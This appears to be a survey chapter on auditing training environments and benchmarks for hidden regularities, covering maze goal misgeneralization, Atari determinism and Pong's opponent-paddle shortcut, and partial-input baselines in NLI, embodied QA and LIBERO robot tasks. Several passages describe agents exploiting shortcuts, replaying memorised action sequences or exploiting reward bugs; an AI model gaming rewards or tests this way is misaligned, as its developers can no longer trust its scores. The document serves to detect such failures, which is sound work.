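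In mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares, methods that rely on random generation performed much worse than a generator that Mead's team trained. This generator builds the maze while the agent explores it, so it gets feedback on each part of the maze instead of a single score at the end. It performed better over eight runs but took about four times as long to train. The method also requires knowing which parameters affect what the agent currently sees, which is straightforward in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game.

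Recent projects use language models to write the environments. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both policies and environments, which compete in a zero-sum game. Finding the policy with the best worst-case return is computationally intractable in this setting, so these methods must approximate the adversary too.

Variety is another difficulty, because a designer that produces similar worlds tests few regularities. *SPADE* (2026) trains a model to design environments based on an external collection of texts. On a diversity scale where 1 means all environments differ, its environments scored 0.68 with the collection and 0.04 without it. Rewarding variety may not solve the problem, since earlier work by Ivison found that models learned to exploit such rewards.

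### What the search could tell an auditor

All these methods aim to train better agents, but the levels they select could also be evidence about the generator. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of ordinary levels but in half of the levels the search keeps, while the number of walls is about the same in both groups. An auditor who compared the two groups parameter by parameter would see that the cheese's position differed the most, even if nobody had suspected that parameter beforehand.

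No study appears to have tested whether people or programs can find an unknown regularity this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in most settings, the search chose distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them, but they had decided in advance which levels counted as distinguishing. A direct test would be to plant a regularity in a generator and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it from the selected levels.

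The auditor would probably need to separate the search from the training. If the agent learns from the selected levels, its regret in them falls, and they may drop out of the store, so the evidence would be lost. The auditor could log every level that enters the store, or train a pilot agent in the ordinary way and then search for levels where it fails, without training it further. The pilot may never reach the cheese in those levels, so its past returns would be of little use for estimating regret. The auditor would instead need a shortest-path solver or a second agent, preferably one that hadn't learned the same proxy.

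High regret can also mean that a level is difficult. An agent that navigates poorly does badly in long, winding mazes whatever its goal is, so the comparison would produce some false positives. Moving the cheese while keeping the walls fixed would help tell the two explanations apart.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating the comparison. Its system, WEDGE, tests agents that search for objects in computer-generated houses. WEDGE shows a language model 15 successful and 15 failed attempts, and the model proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference and writes code to compute it. WEDGE then computes the feature for all the recorded attempts and compares the success rate in the third with the highest values to the rate in the third with the lowest. For one agent, the best feature was the target's visibility, with a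 gap of 28.5 percentage points.

WEDGE is designed to find weaknesses, though, not proxies. The language model builds its features from a list of measurements that the researchers wrote, such as path length and number of rooms. The system also discards any feature that doesn't vary across the recorded attempts. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it would remove a hidden regularity that holds in every level, such as cheese that is always in the corner.

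A language model can also guess at such an invariant without a search. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a model that read text versions of mazes and the agent's paths suggested that the agent might have learned to go to a fixed cheese location. This was one of several hypotheses to test, including confusion by fake cheeses. An auditor could get such a list with almost no work and use it to choose which parameters to vary first.

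### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

The theory assumes that the search can reach distinguishing levels. A generator that always puts the cheese in the corner produces none, so replaying its levels can't help. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, the search succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random square.

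Someone has to write those layout edits, but doing so takes less foresight than naming the proxy. A general rule such as "move any object anywhere" would include moving the cheese even if nobody suspected that its position mattered. However, layout edits would never reveal that a simulator computes collisions wrongly.

The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the two goals. This is a strong assumption, since developers have usually tested the reward code least in rare situations. If a bug gave the mouse extra reward in a few odd mazes, the search could select those mazes, and the agent could learn to exploit the bug. An auditor who inspected the selected levels might at least notice something strange.

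A bug that removes reward is harder to find this way. In the AntMaze fault described earlier, the ant received no reward even when it reached the goal, so every policy had the same measured return, and a regret estimate based on those returns would be zero. A solver that computes the best return from the maze itself, without calling the reward code, would give a high regret when the ant reached the goal but scored zero.

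## Atari Pong: an opponent that gives away the ball's position

The positions of the coin and the cheese were regularities in level layout. Researchers have also found two regularities in the dynamics of Atari games: the games replay exactly, and the opponent in Pong reveals where the ball is.

These games belong to the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets software play dozens of games from the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick actions and receives a reward when the game's score changes. Researchers introduced the environment in 2013, and hundreds of papers have used it. Part of its appeal is that the games' makers worked outside AI research, so no researcher could have designed them to suit a favourite method. But the games are harder to audit because their source code is proprietary, so people who train agents on them can't look up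 how an opponent moves.

### The same game every time

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of random numbers. Each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence, without looking at the screen.

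Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that is designed to do this. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In effect it is an attack agent, since it earns reward without learning to play. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. In Machado and colleagues' own tests, it scored 6,909 in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It did badly in some other games, such as Freeway, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2.

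The team's remedy, called sticky actions, makes the environment sometimes ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one:

executed action = new action with probability 1 − ς, or previous action with probability ς

With ς = 0.25, the value they tested, a new action takes effect immediately three times out of four. If the agent keeps asking for the same action, the delay is exactly k steps with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times would run without delay only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent that watches the screen can see that its paddle or ship is slightly out of place and correct for it.

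Sticky actions cut the Brute's score in Asterix from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123. Waiting a random number of steps at the start was simpler but less effective, because the rest of the game remained deterministic and methods like the Brute still did well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default. They typically lowered scores there too, but the better of two learning algorithms still scored higher.

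An auditor could have found the determinism without training anything, by playing the same list of random actions under two different seeds and comparing the results. Gymnasium's environment checker, described earlier, doesn't make this comparison.

### Following the opponent's paddle

Sticky actions disturb the timing of the agent's moves but don't change the relations between objects on the screen. In Pong, the agent moves the right paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game's program controls the left paddle. The first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

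The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is almost always at about the same height as the ball. An agent can use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put its own, and largely ignore the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that agents do this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They had designed agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot takes a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and calculates relations between the objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these relations, and another algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities.

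When the researchers read the Pong agent's tree, they found that the agent chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then looked closely at the opponent for the first time and noticed that it follows the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable guide than the ball, which flickers on the screen. The agent had trained with a repeat probability of 0.25, but this remedy for determinism did not prevent the shortcut.

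To measure the regularity, the team let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean an exact linear relationship. A log of minimums and maximums would not have revealed this, because both heights vary.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary agents, which learn from images, fell to about those of random play. When the team left the opponent out of a SCoBot's inputs during training, along with some other features they considered unimportant, it learned to play with the opponent visible or invisible. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 scored by a SCoBot with all its inputs, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to beat it.

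### What saliency maps showed

Most agents have no decision tree to read. A common way to examine them is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the method is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again, and measure how far its output moves:

S(x, y) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

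Here I is the original image, I′ is the same image blurred around the point (x, y), and π is the list of the network's scores for the possible actions. Repeating this across the screen produces a map, with high values where blurring changes the scores most.

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to a Pong agent that beat the opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the maps, however, the agent attended to little except its own paddle as the ball approached, and to the ball after the winning shot. They inferred that it was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves, and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

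The second part of that inference anticipated the later finding, but the researchers didn't identify the opponent's paddle as a cue. Their maps gave them little reason to, since the agent seemed to be paying attention to its own paddle. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made of their image-based agents instead highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player could produce such a map by watching the ball and aiming away from the opponent, but so could an agent that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, because the map shows only which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, not how it uses them.

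Saliency maps expose a shortcut better when it has its own place on the screen. In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the image that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. The two groups' play looked the same, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. Among 31 students who watched one agent of each type play Breakout, the share who identified the agent without hints as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when they also saw the maps. Pong has no such suspicious object, since a player has good reasons to look at the opponent.

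Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps. Of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that they collected from 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. Maps highlighted the gap that an agent had made in the wall, which seemed to show that the agent was aiming there. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the gap was on the other side, the highlighting didn't move with it. They recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the state of the game.

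### Freezing the paddle

Changing the state of an Atari game is awkward without its source code. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does it by editing the game's memory as it runs, which requires working out which memory locations to change. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

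The Lazy Enemy variation is an intervention test, like moving the coin in CoinRun. The opponent plays normally while the ball is coming towards it. Once it has returned the ball, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the same height until the agent hits the ball back. The ball moves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer tracks it when the agent needs to know where the ball is going.

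An agent trained on ordinary Pong with the PPO algorithm scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. A second PPO agent, trained against the lazy opponent from the start, scored 18.1 against it. The changed game is therefore at least as winnable as the original, and the first agent did badly in it because of what it had learned.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, again with a repeat probability of 0.25. The agents had trained only on the original games, and each played 30 attempts per version. In Pong, the six image-based algorithms had these scores, shown with those of people from a study described below:

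| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the random-play score in each version and calculated the relative change. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a fall of 85%. IMPALA's score above random fell by only about 10%. IMPALA uses a more complex network and a different training procedure, and it isn't clear which of these helped. Two PPO agents that saw simplified images, with the background removed, also did fairly well, with their scores falling from 18 and 19 to 12. The regularity was available to every agent, but some depended on it much less than others.

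All the algorithms did worse overall on the variations. IMPALA held up best among the six, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, which is a little surprising given how badly they did when Pong's opponent was invisible. Their results show that an algorithm can do well on average across games and still fail completely in one of them.

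### Why test on easier games

An agent may score lower on a changed game simply because the new version is harder. This could explain the lower scores in earlier studies, which tested DQN agents on more difficult versions of Atari games. Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so a player with the intended skill should score at least as well as before. If the agent's score collapses, difficulty can't be the reason, so the agent must have learned something other than that skill.

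In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road full of moving cars. In a variation where all the cars are stopped, people's average score rose from 18 to 36, while PPO's fell from 31 to 8.

The argument depends on the variations being no harder than the original games, so the team tested them on people recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. They received a bonus for high scores. The researchers kept data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

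This is reasonable evidence that most of the variations aren't harder, but it has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice (though tiredness would work the other way). People could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. Only about eight or nine people played each game. In Pong, they averaged −15 and −12 in the two versions on a scale that ends at −21, so they had little room to get worse. The PPO agent that reached 18.1 after training against the lazy opponent is better evidence that this version isn't harder.

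That check is worth repeating for every variation, because it doesn't always succeed. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her captured joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts in *HackAtari*, their PPO agent's score dropped from 1,838 to zero. But an agent trained on the safer version also scored zero. It had no monkeys to punch for easy points, and random exploration apparently never reached the joey. People found the game much easier, but PPO had more trouble learning it, so the original agent's drop to zero doesn't show that it relied on a hidden invariant.

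### Could the agent just be confused?

Even an easier game may be unfamiliar to a neural network. An agent trained on ordinary Pong has never encountered an opponent's paddle that stays still while the ball moves away from it. Perhaps the agent had learned to track the ball well, and the new scene disrupted its output. The low score would then show that the network is fragile, but not that it had been using the paddle to find the ball.

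Something similar probably happened in Boxing. When Blüml and colleagues turned the player's character red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were unaffected, which suggests that the image-based network no longer recognised its own character.

Blüml and colleagues reply that people adapt easily to these simplifications, so an agent that chose its actions for the right reasons should too. This answers the objection that the game is harder, but only partly answers the one about unfamiliar input. People have a lifetime of experience with objects that stop moving or change colour. An agent without that experience could have learned the right skill for the original game and still play badly after a small change.

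In Pong, the SCoBot's decision tree explicitly uses the distance between the paddles, so we don't have to infer the dependence from a low score. The frozen paddle also introduces no new colours or shapes, unlike the red boxer. The evidence is less direct for the image-based agents, but their performance collapsed both when the opponent's paddle was hidden and when it was frozen. These are quite different changes, and reliance on the paddle explains both results.

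An auditor could test this further by recording where the agent's paddle goes. If the agent is following the opponent, its paddle should settle at a height that depends on where the opponent froze, wherever the ball is. A confused agent would not be expected to do this. The auditor should also watch for side effects, since Atrey and colleagues warn that interventions can change more than the experimenter intended. Freezing the opponent's paddle has one such effect, because the opponent starts its next return from a different place. This mostly handicaps the opponent, so it can't easily explain why the agent loses, but it makes the score a less exact measure of how well the agent catches the ball.

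### What could be done before training

Like moving the coin, freezing the paddle requires a trained agent, so it can keep a flawed agent from being deployed but can't be done before the first training run. In Atari this is a minor drawback, since most of Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents took four to six hours to train and editing the memory hardly slows the game. The delay would matter more in an environment where a pilot agent takes weeks to train.

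Delfosse and colleagues, however, measured the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball with an agent that moved at random. An auditor with access to object positions could therefore calculate the same figure for every pair of objects before any training. Pong has only three moving objects, so the opponent's paddle would stand out. The auditor could then train a small pilot agent and test it first with that paddle frozen. This test is needed because a high correlation only shows that an agent could use the paddle, and IMPALA's results suggest that some agents hardly use it.

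## Simulated robot tasks that can be solved with an input removed

A partial-input baseline removes a whole input, such as the camera image or the instruction. The auditor can therefore start with a less specific suspicion than in the Pong test, where freezing the paddle checks whether a trained agent relies on a cue that somebody already suspects. The masked CoinRun policy was a partial-input baseline. Researchers developed the method on text datasets and later applied it to simulated houses and robot arms.

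### Answering from half of the question

In textual inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral), or is definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

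To see what this gap means, suppose the classifier knew the answer for a share k of the pairs and gave the most common label for the rest:

0.670 = k + (1 − k) × 0.343

This gives k = 0.327 / 0.657, or about 0.5. In this simplified picture, the hypothesis alone was enough to determine the answer in about half of the pairs. Luck can't explain the gap, because a guesser's score on 10,000 test pairs would rarely be more than one point from 34.3%.

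The cause was how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They received a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or described someone as sleeping. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions had included an example with the words "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of entailment. Each pair was fine on its own, so nobody could have found the problem by checking pairs one at a time.

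*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the pairs. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did much better on other models' pairs than on the crowd-written pairs in SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares patterns. A developer who uses several language models to write training tasks may therefore get less variety than expected.

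Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

In the third step, the auditor trains a new model without the input, which shows what the environment allows any agent to do without it. Switching off the input in a finished agent would show only what that agent relies on. The baseline doesn't require a finished agent, so the auditor can run it before the main training run, often with a much smaller model.

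### Questions about a house, answered without entering it

In embodied question answering, an agent in a simulated house receives a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent has to find the car, look at it and answer. The first dataset for this task, EQA, had 8,985 questions generated from templates.

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tested models that received only the question. One of them looked up the same question in the training set, or the most similar one, and gave its most frequent answer. The table compares its accuracy with that of two agents, PACMAN and NMC, which walked through the house:

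| Method | Start 10 steps from the object | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Question only, by lookup | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| NMC | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

When the agents started 30 or more steps away, looking up the question worked better than exploring the house. Another question-only model, a simple classifier that used the average of the question's word representations, beat both agents in every case except against NMC at 10 steps.

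The generator had left two things predictable. All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and many questions had one answer that was much more common than the others. The dataset's designers had tried to prevent the second problem by removing questions with a normalised entropy below 0.5. Normalised entropy usually means

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log K

where K is the number of possible answers and p₁, p₂ and so on are their frequencies. H is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all answers are equally common. But a question with two possible answers has an H of 0.53 when one of them is right 88% of the time, so it would pass the filter. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, found that half of the bathtubs in EQA were grey.

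Thomason and colleagues retrained the question-answering model with each input in turn replaced by zeros. On an expanded version of the dataset, the model scored 48.8% with only the question, 44.2% with only the images and 64.0% with both. Always giving a common answer scored 19.8%. The images helped, but the researchers had supplied the last five images from a perfect route to the object. Agents that had to find their own way mostly lost this advantage.

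The shortcut is easier to notice if developers score navigation separately from answers. In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), the question-only baseline had the best answer accuracy, but its navigation was no better than random.

A better generator can remove this kind of regularity. Thomason and colleagues ran the same test on IQUAD V1, whose designers arranged objects randomly to make the common answers less useful. The dataset has two kinds of yes-or-no question and one kind with four possible answers, so chance is the average of 50%, 50% and 25%, or 41.7%. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the image-only model at most 43.5%, and the full model 88.3% in new scenes.

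Results on a third task, Room-to-Room, show that an agent's success rate without images can depend on how it is trained. The agent follows written directions through images of real homes. When training always moved it along the correct route, it reached the destination in new homes in 22.1% of attempts without images and 19.6% with them. When it followed its own choices during training, it succeeded in 13.9% of attempts without images and 21.8% with them. An auditor who had tried only the second method would have concluded that the directions were useless without images, because a simple scripted walk succeeded in 16.3% of attempts.

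### LIBERO without reading the instruction

LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. People demonstrated each task 50 times. Developers use the demonstrations to train vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction, then output movements. These models learn by imitation instead of from a reward, but a hidden invariant can mislead them in the same way as agents trained on a reward. Most developers report results on four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

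In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers from March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO. To test what a high score requires, they built a small model of 90 million parameters that received a learned code for the task's number instead of the written instruction. It succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on LIBERO's Spatial tasks (the best published result was 99.8%), 100.0% on Object (100.0%), 98.8% on Goal (99.5%) and 92.4% on Long (98.8%).

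The small model still had information identifying the task, so the result shows only that LIBERO doesn't require a robot to understand language. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers tested several saved versions of the model on each suite and reported the best score.

Jiang and colleagues also drew new starting positions from LIBERO's own generator and retested three published models on them. The models' success rates changed by less than one percentage point. Fresh levels from the same generator keep its regularities, as in the corridor example. In CALVIN, another benchmark, the blocks start in varied positions during training but in fixed positions in the test. When the researchers varied the test positions within the training range, one model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

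### Moving the salad dressing

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's scenes more substantially. In the original test, the instruction, objects and background are the same as in training, and the objects start close to their training positions. *LIBERO-PRO* tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the original test.

When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When objects were moved to new places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 kept a success rate of 38% on the Goal suite.

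Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by progressively larger distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Their paper didn't define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, which puts the thresholds at about 14 cm and 28 cm.

Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on these files again, together with RageVLA, a model they had designed to cope with such changes. Each figure below comes from 200 attempts, and the two figures in each cell are for the two directions along the table:

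| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91%, 92% | 98%, 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5%, 61% | 88%, 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5%, 18.5% | 90.5%, 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5%, 7% | 86.5%, 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0%, 0% | 44.5%, 26% |

π0.5 declines steadily, so a single threshold hides how much it has already lost at 14 cm. The last row is unfair to both models. At 35 cm, half of the attempts were impossible, mostly because the target was out of the arm's reach or the basket was no longer on the table. In the possible attempts, RageVLA succeeded 83% and 52% of the time, and π0.5 still never did.

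Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. It still scored 81.5% with reworded instructions, but this is weak evidence that it understood language, because its success on the Object suite hardly changed when the researchers gave it no instruction at all. Only the Long suite showed a large drop without instructions. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, the model almost always failed and tended to carry out the original task.

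More varied training data helped with some changes more than others. After further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% across all the changes. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% for new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% for new starting poses.

### Two shortcuts that look alike

A robot arm that returns to an object's old position may be using the shortcut of recognising the scene and repeating the task that belongs to it, or that of linking the object's name in the instruction to its usual position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished between these shortcuts in six models by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object.

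OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training task, even though it was now somewhere else, so they were using the instruction only to select a memorized location. Deleting the instruction would expose the first shortcut but could miss the second, because a model that uses the second still needs the instruction.

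π0.5 had another surprise. The researchers measured its attention, which determines how much each part of the network reads from each other part. After they moved a wine bottle, the attention from the bottle's name shifted to the bottle's new position. Yet in their tests with moved objects, the arm mostly still went to the old place. As with the saliency maps in Pong, the attention alone didn't reveal how the model used what it saw.

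Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. One goes through the image, where the network matches the object's name to what the camera shows, and the other goes directly from the words to the movement. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route increased it to 64. The network could use the image to find the object, but the direct route usually overrode the image route.

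In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so removing one does not reveal the conflict between them. It appears only in a distinguishing level, where the routes lead to different places.

The researchers used this result to correct the model while it ran, by strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one. On the Object suite with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. π0.5 had therefore already learned some of the necessary skill that its ordinary behaviour didn't show.

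### Faults in the test, and the best current scores

Singh and Kanjilal found a bug in the code for the LIBERO-PRO tests that reword the instruction or set a new task. The new text goes into the task file, but the program that loads the task takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. Unless a developer works around this, the robot receives the old instruction. A robot that obeyed it perfectly would fail the new-task test, because the program checks for the new goal, and the rewording test would repeat the original test.

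In an independent rerun reported in an online discussion of the code, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of new-task attempts with the old instruction and 26% with the right one, which suggests that the fault matters. Its score on reworded instructions stayed at 96%. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which results on the public leaderboard were affected. The fault doesn't affect the finding that models fail when objects move, since the instruction is supposed to stay the same in that test.

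The leaderboard's overall average is also misleading. OpenVLA scores 52% overall despite scoring zero on every test that moves objects or sets a new task. Most of its score comes from tests that change the objects' appearance or the wording, where a memorised movement still works.

As of November 2026, RageVLA has the best overall score among vision-language-action models, at 72%, or 73% for a larger version. The previous best was 53%, by π0.5. On average, RageVLA succeeds in 59% of attempts with moved objects, against 21% for π0.5, and in 52% of new tasks, against 26% for π0.5 with the right instruction. RageVLA's scores in these two tests vary widely between suites, from 94% and 96% on Object to only 36% and 20% on Goal.

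To achieve this, Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 demonstrations in which nearly every object stood somewhere new, and gave the model an explicit list of the objects and their positions. They didn't test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But RageVLA clearly uses the list. When they swapped the positions in it and left the camera images alone, success in the original Object scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. They didn't vary the colours and textures of objects in training, and RageVLA succeeds in only 45% of Long tasks when objects look different.

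ASPIRE does better than models trained on demonstrations when objects are moved or tasks are new, because it has a language model write and debug a program for each task. With its strongest language model, it succeeds nearly every time. Singh and Kanjilal caution that ASPIRE used its own test layouts and extra information about depth and object outlines. In one comparison, it also needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. Still, its results suggest that most of these tests are solvable and that the models trained on demonstrations could improve a lot.

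### What a low score leaves open

Jiang and colleagues' small model did much worse on some other benchmarks, scoring 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best published result was 79.2%, and 0% on SimplerEnv, where the best was 97.9%. The researchers took the low scores to mean that these benchmarks have no such shortcut. The scores don't establish this, because a different small model might have found one.

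The first model's score of zero on SimplerEnv did not show that a high score requires general ability. Developers can train on any data they like for this benchmark, so the same researchers recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in simulation, close to the official test conditions. Policies with just 22 million parameters, trained on these demonstrations, scored 94.8%, compared with 95.8% for a much larger general model.

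Feng and colleagues constructed an example where every partial-input baseline must fail. They added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two words together determine the label:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model given only one of the words can be right at most one time in three, but a model given both can be right every time without understanding either sentence.

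Something similar happens in real data. On SNLI, a stronger hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the pairs the first model had got wrong. For example, the word "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because people in photo captions usually smile at cameras. A generated house could have the same kind of regularity if the goal were on the left whenever the door and the carpet had the same colour, even though neither colour would be informative on its own.

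A high score with partial input doesn't prove that a model with the full input uses the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model had answered correctly and edited the part of the input that model hadn't seen, so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the edited part, even though their training data contained the shortcut.

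### Scoring single features

A partial-input baseline shows how much an input gives away, but not which part of it is responsible. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test for single features, such as the presence of one word. They argue that in a language task no single word should predict the answer. For each feature, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

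where n is the number of times the feature occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with a given answer, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, equivalent to a z of about 5. They still found a very large number of informative words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to".

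This test transfers well to generators, because an auditor can produce as many levels as needed. Suppose a goal should be on the left in half of all levels, regardless of where a red door is. If the goal is on the left in 98% of the levels with the door on the left, the auditor needs about 27 such levels to reach a z-score of 5. If it is on the left in 52% of them, the auditor needs about 15,600. With millions of levels, even trivial deviations will pass the threshold, so effect size matters as well as significance.

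Gardner and colleagues also show why more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a data collector rejects a share r of the examples that pair a feature with one of two answers, and draws a replacement each time. An example with that feature then has the other answer with probability 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, this is two in three, however many examples are collected.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use a text-only baseline to score each question in a test set. They divide the set into five parts, train the model on four of them, and use it to answer the fifth without images. They repeat this for each part, so every question gets a score from a model that didn't train on it. Questions with high scores can probably be answered without the images.

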